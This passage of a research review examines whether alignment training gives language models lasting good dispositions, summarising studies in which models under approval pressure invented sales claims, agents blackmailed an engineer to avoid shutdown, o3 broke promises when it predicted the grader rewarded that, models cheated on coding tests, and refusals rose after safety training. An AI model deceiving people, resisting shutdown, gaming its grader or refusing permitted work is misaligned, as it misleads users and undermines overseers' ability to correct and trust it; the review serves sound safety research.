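They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. The second method, text feedback, adds the audience's thoughts to the loss:

J = −log π( winning message | item ) − λ · Σ log π( thoughts of member i | item, both messages )

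The sum runs over all 20 members, and λ was 1. The model thus learns to write winning messages and to predict what people will think of a message. Stable Alignment's imitation and self-critic stages split these two tasks in much the same way, and the main difference between the methods is what the audience wants.

The table shows how often each trained model beat its original version with the test audience, and how often GPT-4o found deception in the trained model's messages. Deception means misrepresenting the product in the sales arena and spreading disinformation in the other two.

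| Arena and model | Win rate, rejection fine-tuning | Win rate, text feedback | Deception before | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
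| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in campaign messages also increased, from 26.7% to about 30% for Qwen and from 23.0% to about 25% for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media increased too, but stayed below 2%.

Llama's social-media posts were the exception, becoming more popular and less false. The 2.3-percentage-point drop after text feedback is larger than any increase in sales or elections in the table. So competing for approval doesn't always make a model less honest.

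El and Zou summarise their results with relative changes, which make small increases look large. Their 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's change from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 posts to 49. That increase is too large to attribute to chance, but Qwen's increase in misrepresentation, from about 9 sales pitches to 15, could be due to chance. Their summary also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the first figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning increased deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

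The harms also depended on who was in the audience. El and Zou repeated the training with audience members described by age, sex, education, income and where they lived, instead of biographies. The models' win rates improved by about as much as before, or more. On average, misrepresentation still rose by 18% and populism by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

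### Why approval can reward invention

The simulated customers saw the two sales pitches but not the product description, so they couldn't tell whether a claim was true. One description of a watch case didn't mention its material, and neither did the original model's pitch. After text feedback, the model advertised "soft and flexible silicone". An invented detail like this can make a pitch more appealing, and the customers can't penalise it.

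Selection then makes such details more common. Suppose 4% of a model's drafts contain an invented detail, and such a draft beats an honest one 60% of the time. About 4.8% of the winning drafts will contain one. The next version of the model trains on those winners, so it invents details slightly more often, even though nobody asked it to. (These figures are invented too.)

Deception can't explain most of the gain in sales. With text feedback, Llama's win rate was 5.9 points above even, while its rate of misrepresentation rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points. The rest probably came from livelier writing or a better choice of what to mention. A company could therefore discard the pitches GPT-4o flags as misleading and keep nearly all the benefit, if GPT-4o catches most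 of the deception. El and Zou checked 100 of GPT-4o's labels by hand and agreed with 88.

RLHF has the same weakness, because a reward model learns what people approve of, and people often approve of claims they can't check. The shopping chatbots that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings learned to please customers who later regretted their purchases. In El and Zou's study, the trained Llama's product descriptions were about as persuasive to real people as to simulated customers, although El and Zou suggest that real users might resist better because they can draw on outside knowledge. When asked which of two descriptions would make them more likely to buy, people chose the trained model's over the original model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), compared with 55.9% for simulated customers.

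This is some of the best evidence that behaviour learned in a simulation carries over to people, but it concerns salesmanship rather than good conduct. Good conduct would carry over only if the simulated audience rewarded it and the model kept it up when a later audience rewarded something else.

### A learner that counts rewards

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) analyse how long such conduct should last. In their model, an agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and following a rule that conflicts with it. For example, an assistant may receive an urgent request to share a confidential document. Many copies of the agent face the same choice, and the environment rewards one of the two actions. Copies that take the rewarded action multiply, while the others disappear.

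Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of rounds. If a share f of the copies chooses the task, and each successful copy leaves m successors, the population's long-run growth rate is

G(f) = log m + 0.8 · log f + 0.2 · log(1 − f)

This is highest when f is 0.8, so the best population divides its copies between the task and the rule in the same proportions as the environment rewards them. If every copy chose the task, the population would die out the first time the environment rewarded the rule. The result depends on the same choice being rewarded for every copy at a given time. If the rewarded choice were set separately for each copy, always choosing the task would be best.

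An agent doesn't know these proportions in advance, so Brennan and colleagues give it a counting rule. In each situation, it chooses the task with probability

f = (α + k) / (α + β + n)

Here n is the number of times the situation has come up, and k is the number of times the environment rewarded the task in it. The constants α and β describe the agent's starting tendency, which is 50% if both are 1. After 100 requests for confidential documents in which people never rewarded sharing, the probability of sharing falls to 1/102, or about 1%. Brennan and colleagues call this process socialization when people supply the rewards.

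The value of the task doesn't appear in the formula, so a more urgent request doesn't make the agent more likely to break the rule. By contrast, an agent that gives the task and the rule fixed weights will almost always break the rule for a valuable enough task, unless the task's weight is zero.

Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model learned from human comparisons can weigh the task and the rule differently in different situations, so RLHF may not resemble the agent with fixed weights. Their theory is therefore an argument against fixed trade-offs and doesn't show that socialization is more robust than RLHF.

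The counting rule also doesn't generalise. In a new situation, the agent goes back to its starting tendency, which here means breaking the rule half the time. Brennan and colleagues therefore consider a version that averages over earlier situations, giving more weight to similar ones. Under this version, the agent's tendency to break a rule can never exceed the higher of its starting tendency and its tendency in the most permissive situation it has met. This limit gives little protection if the agent has often seen the task rewarded. The agent has to recognise that the new request resembles those in which the rule applied, and the theory doesn't explain how it learns to do that. A jailbreak that disguises a request as a film scene exploits a failure to recognise this resemblance.

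### How long socialization lasts

Suppose people teach the agent a rule over h encounters, never rewarding the task. The agent then moves to an automated environment that rewards only the task. After n encounters there, its probability of breaking the rule is

f = (α + n) / (α + β + h + n)

If α and β are equal, this reaches one half when n equals h, so 1,000 task-only encounters reverse what the agent learned in 1,000 human ones.

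The first violation comes much sooner. If h is large, the chance of a violation at the nth encounter is roughly n/h, and the chance of no violation by then is roughly e^(−n²/2h), which falls to one half when n is about 1.18 times the square root of h. With α and β both 1 and h at 1,000, the exact calculation gives 37 encounters. With 100 copies running at once, at least one will probably have committed a violation by their fourth encounter. A hundred times as much training multiplies the time to the first violation by only about ten, so a model can keep its general tendency long after it has become unsafe to rely on.

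All this assumes that the agent never forgets. Brennan and colleagues also describe a learner that does forget, because it moves its probability a tenth of the way towards each new reward. Seven task-only encounters are enough to reverse its behaviour, however long people trained it beforehand.

### What small networks learned

Real models learn by adjusting network weights, not by keeping counts, so Brennan and colleagues also tested small neural networks. Each network received the value of the task and the importance of the rule as numbers, and output a probability of choosing the task. People never rewarded choosing the task in 60 of the 144 combinations of these numbers. The networks trained for 20,000 rounds in this human environment, then for 3,000 rounds in which only choosing the task earned a reward.

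The experiment varied the training method and the training data. Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward, while others used reinforcement learning to repeat their own rewarded actions. Some trained only on the newest round, while others had full replay, drawing examples from everything they had seen so far.

The table gives the probability of breaking the rule in cases where people had never rewarded breaking it. The last column was measured before the task-only rounds, on a task twice as valuable as any in training.

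| Learner | After task-only training | With a much more valuable task |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | 13% | 50% |
| Prediction, full replay | 12% | 9% |
| Prediction, newest round only | Over 99% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning, full replay | About 0% | 69% |
| Reinforcement learning, newest round only | 100% | 83% |

The networks with full replay kept behaving well during task-only training, but those without it stopped. Without replay, the prediction networks broke the rule more than 97% of the time after three or four task-only encounters per situation, and longer human training didn't help. With full replay, each tenfold increase in human training made the prediction network's behaviour take about nine times as long to reverse, close to the theoretical prediction.

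However, with full replay, the later training wasn't task-only. By the end, the networks were drawing from 20,000 human rounds and 3,000 task-only ones, so 87% of their examples still came from the human environment. The experiment therefore shows that a network keeps its good conduct if it continues to train on examples from that environment, but not that the conduct would survive training without them. Keeping only the latest 2,000 rounds for replay gave little protection, presumably because the task-only rounds soon replaced all of the human ones.

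The training target mattered more in unfamiliar situations. The reinforcement-learning network with full replay kept its good conduct throughout the task-only rounds, yet it broke the rule 69% of the time when the task became much more valuable. The prediction network without replay handled the valuable task fairly well but lost its good conduct almost at once in task-only training. How well behaviour lasts through later training is therefore a poor guide to how well it generalises to new situations, and vice versa.

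Generalisation was also unpredictable. Brennan and colleagues gave one prediction network a seemingly helpful extra input that marked the situations in which people never rewarded the task. With the valuable task, this network broke the rule 43% of the time, compared with 8% for the same network without the extra input. Across five repetitions, the rate with the extra input ranged from 13% to 96%.

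### From small networks to language models

These networks have about 1,200 parameters, while even the small language models in this debate have billions. The networks also receive the value of the task and the importance of the rule as exact numbers, whereas a language model has to infer both from text. A language model also starts with a great deal of knowledge about rules from pretraining, which might make good conduct harder to erase or easier to restore.

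The networks are more useful for suggesting what to test, most obviously replay, which means mixing earlier safety examples into later training. A developer can do this, but someone who downloads an open model and fine-tunes it to sell watch cases may have neither the examples nor any wish to use them. Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment on an open language model that would vary replay, the training target and the order of the two environments. They haven't run it, and they say their results don't establish how deployed language models behave.

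The order of training matters because a learner using the counting rule is also slow to lose a habit it first learned where only the task counts. After about 14 task-only encounters per situation followed by 139 human ones, learners using either the counting rule or the prediction network with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time.

### Moral rewards in games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if they cooperate than if they defect, but each does better still by defecting while the other cooperates. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a small language model on repeated rounds of this game, with moral rewards in place of or alongside the ordinary payoffs. One reward was utilitarian and counted both players' payoffs. Another penalised the model for defecting against a partner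 who had just cooperated.

Moral rewards could undo selfish play that the model had learned earlier. Some of what the model learned from these rewards also carried over to other games with two players and two actions, but not to Defective Coordination, in which both players do best by choosing the action that would count as defection in the prisoner's dilemma. A model that had learned to seek the best joint outcome, rather than just to cooperate, should have switched to that action.

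The learned behaviour also did not hold when Tennant and colleagues swapped the labels of the actions or left out the payoffs. This suggests the model had partly learned which label to pick. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the test games resemble the training game too closely to prove that the model generalises.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) measures transfer between games. It fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, one with selfish preferences and one with moral preferences, on prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player sees the first player's move. It then tested both on trust games, in which the first player decides whether to trust the second, who can return the favour or keep the money.

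| How often the second player returns cooperation or trust | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, first set of payoffs | 0% | 32% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, three other sets of payoffs | 0% | 100% |
| Trust games, average | 55% | 88% |

With the first set of payoffs, the players earn more in total if one defects than if both cooperate, which may be why the moral version usually defected there. Averaged over all four sets, it returned cooperation 83% of the time.

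The moral version remained more cooperative in the trust games, but the average difference between the two versions shrank from 83 points to 33. The difference shrank because the selfish version sometimes returned trust, which it should never have done if it had fully learned to maximise its own payoff. Fine-tuning on one game changed behaviour in another, but much less reliably than in the original game.

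A cooperative model is not necessarily robust. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes that moral constraints can make models easier for selfish agents to exploit. A model that always cooperates looks well behaved with cooperative partners, but a selfish one can exploit it every time.

### When the behaviour carried over

No one seems to have trained a language model in one simulated society and tested it in another with different members and norms. The closest evidence comes from studies that changed the audience, game or reward, and it suggests that three conditions affect whether learned behaviour holds.

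First, for the behaviour to carry over, the new setting has to reward the same thing as the simulation. Llama's sales technique worked on real people because they, like the simulated customers, were choosing the more appealing description. Brennan and colleagues' networks did not keep following the rule through the task-only rounds unless most of their examples still rewarded it.

Second, the model has to recognise that the old behaviour applies in the new situation. Moral play carried over to similar games but failed when the labels changed, and some of the small networks stopped following the rule when the task became more valuable. Stable Alignment partly met this condition, with gains on topics outside its simulation, but those tests did not include any attempts at disguise.

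The third condition is that the reward tracks the conduct people want. If an audience can't tell a true claim from an invented one, behaviour that carries over perfectly to new situations may still be dishonest.

None of these conditions is specific to simulated societies, and none of the experiments compares a society-trained model with an RLHF model under the same change of incentives. Researchers could make this comparison fairly simply by fine-tuning a Stable Alignment model and an RLHF model built on the same base to win over simulated customers, once with a share of each model's original training data mixed in and once without. If both models' behaviour worsened at the same rate, training in a simulated society would have given no extra protection against later incentives, whatever its advantage on HH-A.

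## Do robust answers show a changed disposition?

A model that gives good answers under attack may have acquired a better disposition, or it may only have learned how to answer that kind of attack. Retraining the model to win over simulated customers would help distinguish these possibilities, because it would change what the model is rewarded for. Stable Alignment and MATRIX include few of the other tests that would help. Some methods that don't use a simulated society have better evidence of a broad change.

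### Two explanations and their predictions

Suppose a model gives harmful advice 40% of the time, and training reduces this to 5% on prompts like those in the training data. If training changed the model's disposition, the rate should also be much lower, perhaps 8%, in the many other situations where people might use the model. If the model only learned a response to familiar prompts, the rate should stay close to 40% in situations that look nothing like the data. (These figures are invented.)

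Both explanations fit good results on familiar prompts, so we need other kinds of evidence to choose between them.

| Evidence | If the disposition changed | If the model learned a response to familiar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar prompt formats | Harmful answers become rarer in film scenes and translated requests too. | Harmful answers become rarer mainly in formats that resemble the training data. |
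| Tasks with real actions | A model that advises against theft also won't move stolen money when it controls a bank account. | The model's advice improves, but its actions may not. |
| Further fine-tuning | Most of the improvement survives training on an unrelated task. | Training that leaves out the familiar prompts can easily remove the improvement. |
| Internal representations | The same internal pattern accompanies good conduct in many formats, and suppressing it makes conduct worse in all of them. | The model relies on separate cues for separate formats. |

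None of these tests is decisive alone. Fine-tuning is probably the least informative, because how well a behavior survives it doesn't reliably show whether that behavior is a narrow habit or a broad tendency. Some of the small networks in *Alignment by Socialization* kept following a rule through later training but broke it when the task became more valuable.

### Is a disposition just broad coverage?

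One could object that the distinction is empty because a disposition is just good behaviour across many situations. A developer who covered enough situations in training would then have produced the disposition, and there would be no further question about whether the model "really" has it.

I think much of this is right. We can call something a disposition without assuming a hidden essence behind the behaviour. If training had covered every situation a model would ever encounter, it wouldn't matter much whether the model had a general tendency or a very long list of responses.

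But a disposition also includes what the model would do in situations that nobody has tried, just as salt is soluble even if it never touches water. Two models can behave identically on every prompt so far and differently on the next one, and an attacker will look for that prompt. Since training can't cover every situation, developers need to know how far good behaviour extends beyond the ones it covered, which is a matter of degree that researchers can measure.

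### What Stable Alignment and MATRIX were tested on

| Test | Stable Alignment | MATRIX |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects or datasets outside training | Passed, with higher scores than its RLHF baseline on four benchmarks | Passed, winning most comparisons with its base model |
| Unfamiliar attack formats | Some success on toxic prompts and a few hand-written attacks | Never taken |
| Tasks with real actions | Never taken | Never taken |
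| Further fine-tuning on another task | Never taken | Never taken |
| Internal representations | Never taken | Never taken |

Neither method clearly failed a test, but there were few tests that either could have failed. Stable Alignment's results on HH-A could reflect a changed disposition or just training on similar data. Its realignment data resembled the test, but training on that data also improved its answers to ordinary questions.

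MATRIX's characters take actions only in a written story, as when the robber studies the bank. The researchers tested what the trained model said to users, not what it did with tools. Their idea that simulation activates existing moral knowledge concerns the model's internal workings, but their only evidence for it is the model's answers.

### Reinforcement learning that spread to other subjects

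OpenAI's "Beneficial RL" study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), tested for broad change much more thoroughly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations designed to reward good conduct, and compared that model with one trained on only the ordinary data, using the same amount of computing power.

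A language model wrote the conversations, each of which combined one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or caution about irreversible harm, with one of 12 domains, such as health or law. In one, a user wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes. This would require a firmware update. Training rewarded answers that met written criteria, which in this case meant avoiding a risky update to the whole fleet just to improve its appearance.

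The model did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 alignment evaluations built independently by other researchers or teams, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on three. The evaluations covered deception, cheating on coding tasks and medical advice, among other things, and some involved tool use.

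Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran a stricter test of transfer between subjects, using only health conversations for the special 5%. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations. On coding problems that no honest solution can pass, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The model still cheated a lot, but this is a large change given that its extra training was about health.

They also kept the original conversations and changed only the reward, to favour general helpfulness and following instructions. This didn't significantly improve results on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the beneficial traits had improved results on seven. So the conversations alone didn't cause the gains. Stable Alignment has no comparison that isolates the effect of its simulated society as cleanly.

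Jagadeesh and colleagues then told the model to play a medical adviser who gives inaccurate and misleading guidance. Its average score on five health and mental-health evaluations fell from 0.46 to 0.34, while the comparison model's fell from 0.40 to 0.14. Both models responded about equally to an instruction to be a careful adviser, so the training hadn't simply made the model ignore instructions.

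They also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how much their scores fell.

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Model after Beneficial RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and values | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | −0.27 | −0.16 |

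The model trained on beneficial traits still learned to give bad medical advice, but its behaviour on other subjects worsened much less than the other model's. We would expect roughly this result if it had a broad tendency that narrow training couldn't easily undo. However, the other model had gone through no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a lot of reinforcement learning of any kind might make behaviour harder to change. The table therefore can't show that the beneficial traits were responsible.

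The model also refused more often, with refusals rising from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Refusals don't explain all of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only prompts that neither model refused.

Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used prompts from real use of OpenAI's products. The model improved on 14 of them, but the average gain was only 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37 evaluations. The real prompts may have left less room for improvement. Some of the gain may also appear only on prompts that look like tests.

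Even a broad change need not involve a single disposition. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models across many alignment evaluations and found an average rank correlation of 0.107 between the scores. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. A model that was more honest than others on one test was therefore only slightly more likely to do well on another. A language model's "good character" may be a loose collection of tendencies, some of which training can improve together.

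In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) used their own data to reproduce the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The trained model improved in subjects outside its training and resisted harmful role instructions better. Their results on other models were much weaker. They suggest that their data wasn't good enough to teach those models much, or that newer models had less room to improve.

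Beneficial RL isn't RLHF in the strict sense, because its reward is based on written criteria rather than human comparisons. But it shows that reinforcement learning can produce broad improvements without a simulated society. So the "isolation" to which the Stable Alignment paper attributes fragile behaviour can't be an unavoidable result of training by reward.

### Giving reasons as well as examples

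Anthropic's work comes closer to the original argument for simulated societies, which is that models need to learn why an answer is bad. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied scenarios in which an AI agent can reach its goal or avoid a shutdown by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer over an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in an average of 22% of cases across three such scenarios.

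The researchers first trained the model on similar scenarios in which an assistant behaves well, but about 10,000 examples reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about honesty and the role of AI, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in these answers, but more often explained its ethical reasons. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%, and more data reduced it to about 1%.

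The comparison is imperfect because the extra instructions may have improved the answers in other ways. But the assistant avoided the unethical option in both sets of examples, so showing the model the right action can't alone explain the difference.

The researchers got the same improvement from data that was much less similar to the test. In their "difficult advice" conversations, a user rather than the AI faces the dilemma, and the assistant explains what to do. Training on these conversations made the model behave better when it had to act for itself, although the conversations involved no actions. The conversations totaled 3 million tokens, about 1/28 the size of the largest set of examples that resembled the test.

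The model trained on advice and the models trained on scenarios like those in the test scored about the same on that test, but the model trained on advice did better on a broader assessment of misconduct. This is a problem for the view that a disposition is just broad coverage.

Anthropic saw a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. After training on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, the model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. The blackmail test alone would have made Sonnet 4.5 look safer than it was, and HH-A could likewise make Stable Alignment look safer than it is.

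Claude wrote the advice by drafting an answer, reviewing it against the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution (a document that describes how Claude should behave), and rewriting it. Without the rewrite, the rate of unethical actions was 19% instead of about 1%. This supports the idea that revised answers make good training data, but here a single model did the drafting, reviewing and rewriting, so a grid of a hundred agents wasn't necessary.

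Another experiment trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The improvement from training on the constitution also lasted through later reinforcement learning, but this was a fairly easy test because the later training rewarded harmless behaviour.

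Some results suggest that Claude's good conduct depended partly on the character it was playing, which would mean its good disposition is narrower than it appears. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think.

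### Changing what a model reads about AI

The Anthropic researchers suspected that Claude had picked up some of its bad behaviour from stories about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varying the text about AI in the training data. They either filtered out most of this text or added synthetic documents in which AIs behave well or badly, which made up about 1% of the data.

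They then gave the models questions with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned. In a typical question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the AI's developers or secretly loyal to the AI itself. The researchers had written documents about situations like those in the "article" questions, but none for the "textbook" questions. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any chatbot training.

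| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Training on the documents about good behaviour had a large effect, which carried over to questions the documents didn't cover and persisted after ordinary training with SFT and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned action on 9% of article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data.

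This is good evidence of generalisation by the standards of the Stable Alignment experiments. But both sets of questions dealt with similar themes, and both were multiple choice, so the model never had to write an answer or take any action.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes more realistic tests of the same kind of documents. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs and another copy on 230,000 about badly behaved ones. A third copy skipped midtraining. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning through SFT and reinforcement learning.

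On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked as expected, although the differences were smaller. In written conversations, the copy trained on documents about good AIs and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs did about equally well on five of seven evaluations. The first was better at avoiding blackmail, but the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On agentic tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

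On the tests least like the documents, further reinforcement learning had a bigger effect than the documents did. Behaviour improved during this training on every conversation test except the one about blackmail, even though the training included no safety examples. Both copies trained on extra documents also did at least as well as the third copy in conversation. Perhaps training on text about AI safety made the subject more prominent to the model, and it mattered less whether the AIs in the documents behaved well.

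The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Tice and colleagues included safety examples in later training, while OpenAI left them out to isolate the effect of the documents. The studies also used very different models and later training. Adding the documents late probably isn't the main reason the results differed, because Tice and colleagues found that documents added only in the final tenth of a base model's training gave most of the benefit.

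Anthropic's documents may have had a more lasting effect because they described Claude's values in more detail, or because its later training rewarded harmlessness. The second explanation fits Brennan and colleagues' finding that good behavior lasted in small networks when training kept rewarding it.

This comparison makes Stable Alignment's transfer results less convincing. Its best evidence of generalisation also comes from benchmarks on which the model only had to recognise the better answer. OpenAI's results show that a model can improve on multiple-choice questions about right and wrong without behaving any better as an agent.

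### Looking for values inside the model

Researchers can also look inside a model. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how training a model on one value, such as honesty, would affect its commitment to others.

They began by measuring the actual effects. They trained separate copies of four base models on each of 49 values taken from Anthropic's constitution, using either DPO or SFT. They then tested each copy on 66 values, with scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a is the original model's score for a value and a′ is the score after training on another value, the effect is

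G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls

Suppose a model's score for fairness is 0.6. If training on honesty raises it to 0.8, G is 0.5, because training has closed half of the remaining gap. If the score falls to 0.3, G is −0.5.

To predict these effects, the researchers recorded the base model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. For each value, they averaged the activations for answers that supported the value and subtracted the average for answers that opposed it. The difference is a "persona vector", a direction in the model's activations associated with the value. Two values are similar in this sense if their vectors point in similar directions.

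The best methods based on internal activity had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the effects of training, while comparing written descriptions of the values gave a correlation of only 0.05. Honesty may therefore be closely linked inside the model to a value that sounds unrelated, so that training on one affects the other.

A correlation of 0.45 is useful but far from precise. Its square is about 0.2, so the internal similarities account for roughly a fifth of the variation in the ranking of effects. No method based on similarity could have predicted the ranking perfectly, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect fairness more than training on fairness affects honesty. Even so, such a method could have reached a correlation of about 0.89.

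Liu, Bhatia and colleagues trained 64 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on different sets of six values. To test robustness, they then put an answer that violated one of those values into the conversation and checked whether the model went along with it. Models resisted better when the values in their set had similar persona vectors. The correlation was 0.43, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.12 for similarity between written descriptions.

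This attack resembles HH-A, which also supplies a bad answer. The result suggests that robustness to such answers depends partly on whether the values a model learns fit together, not just on whether its training data contained bad answers. But this is a correlation across models, so it doesn't prove that better-matched values caused the robustness.

The persona vectors came from models before value training, so they help predict how a lesson will spread but can't show whether a given model's disposition has changed. Researchers could test that by examining the Stable Alignment model's activations as it responds to prompts that end with a bad answer, requests framed as film scenes, and translated requests. If the same direction was active whenever the model refused to give harmful help, and suppressing that direction weakened all of these refusals, that would be evidence that the model's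 disposition had changed.

They might instead find separate mechanisms, like the component that Pan and colleagues' model needed to resist one kind of jailbreak but not others. That would look more like a collection of learned cues than a single disposition.

### A model that learned to please its grader

A third possible explanation for good answers is that the model has learned to work out what its grader will approve and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The grader might be a reward model in training, a judge in a test, or software that monitors the model in use.

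Reward-seeking can generalise very widely, unlike a learned response to familiar prompts. A reward-seeking model could behave well in unfamiliar formats and in tasks with real actions, as long as it expected a grader to approve. It might behave badly if it thought there was no grader or the grader seemed to reward something else. When graders reward what developers intend, its behaviour looks the same as that of a model with a good disposition.

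To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

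The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it predicted the grader would reward. When it kept its promise 91% of the time, this went against what the documents said OpenAI's leadership preferred. An ordinary honesty test, whose grader rewards honesty, could have made this model look very trustworthy.

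During training, the same tendency also grew in harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Disagreements between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, had a fairly stable effect on the model's behaviour. Training therefore seems to have increased the grader's influence in particular, rather than making the model more responsive to everyone.

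This may not happen to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. The o3 result is a serious warning about what reinforcement learning can do, but one training run can't show how common the problem is.

More varied training doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, which could help test such arguments.

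Varied training might encourage reward-seeking. A model trained only on coding tasks can do well by learning coding habits. If it trains on coding, medical advice and negotiation, task-specific habits help less, and a general strategy such as "find out what the grader wants" helps more. A general tendency to be honest might also help everywhere, provided that the graders reward honesty. Varied training therefore makes a narrow learned response less likely, but it doesn't determine which general strategy replaces it. Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied safety training improved behaviour, which is compatible with either strategy.

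The same uncertainty applies to Beneficial RL. The model improved on 44 of 53 evaluations, which is hard to explain as a response to familiar prompts, but every evaluation graded the model in some way. The results on real users' prompts make it less likely that the model was only reacting to obvious tests, though Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that test awareness could still have contributed. If a model suspects it is being tested, all behavioural evidence is harder to interpret, because the model may be behaving well only for the test.

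Stable Alignment and MATRIX may have an advantage over RLHF here because they trained the model on fixed records, with no live grader to test answers against. Newer methods that reward a model during negotiation or conversation lose this advantage.

But a model can still learn from fixed records what its graders like. In Stable Alignment's self-critic stage, the model learned to write other agents' comments, which means learning what they approved of. Researchers could test whether its answers depend on this knowledge by giving two copies of the model opposite information about what the raters wanted. If both copies still gave civil advice about the noisy neighbour, that would be evidence against reward-seeking. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 might also pass because it was too weak to connect the information with its own answers, so the researchers would first need to check that it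 could make that connection.
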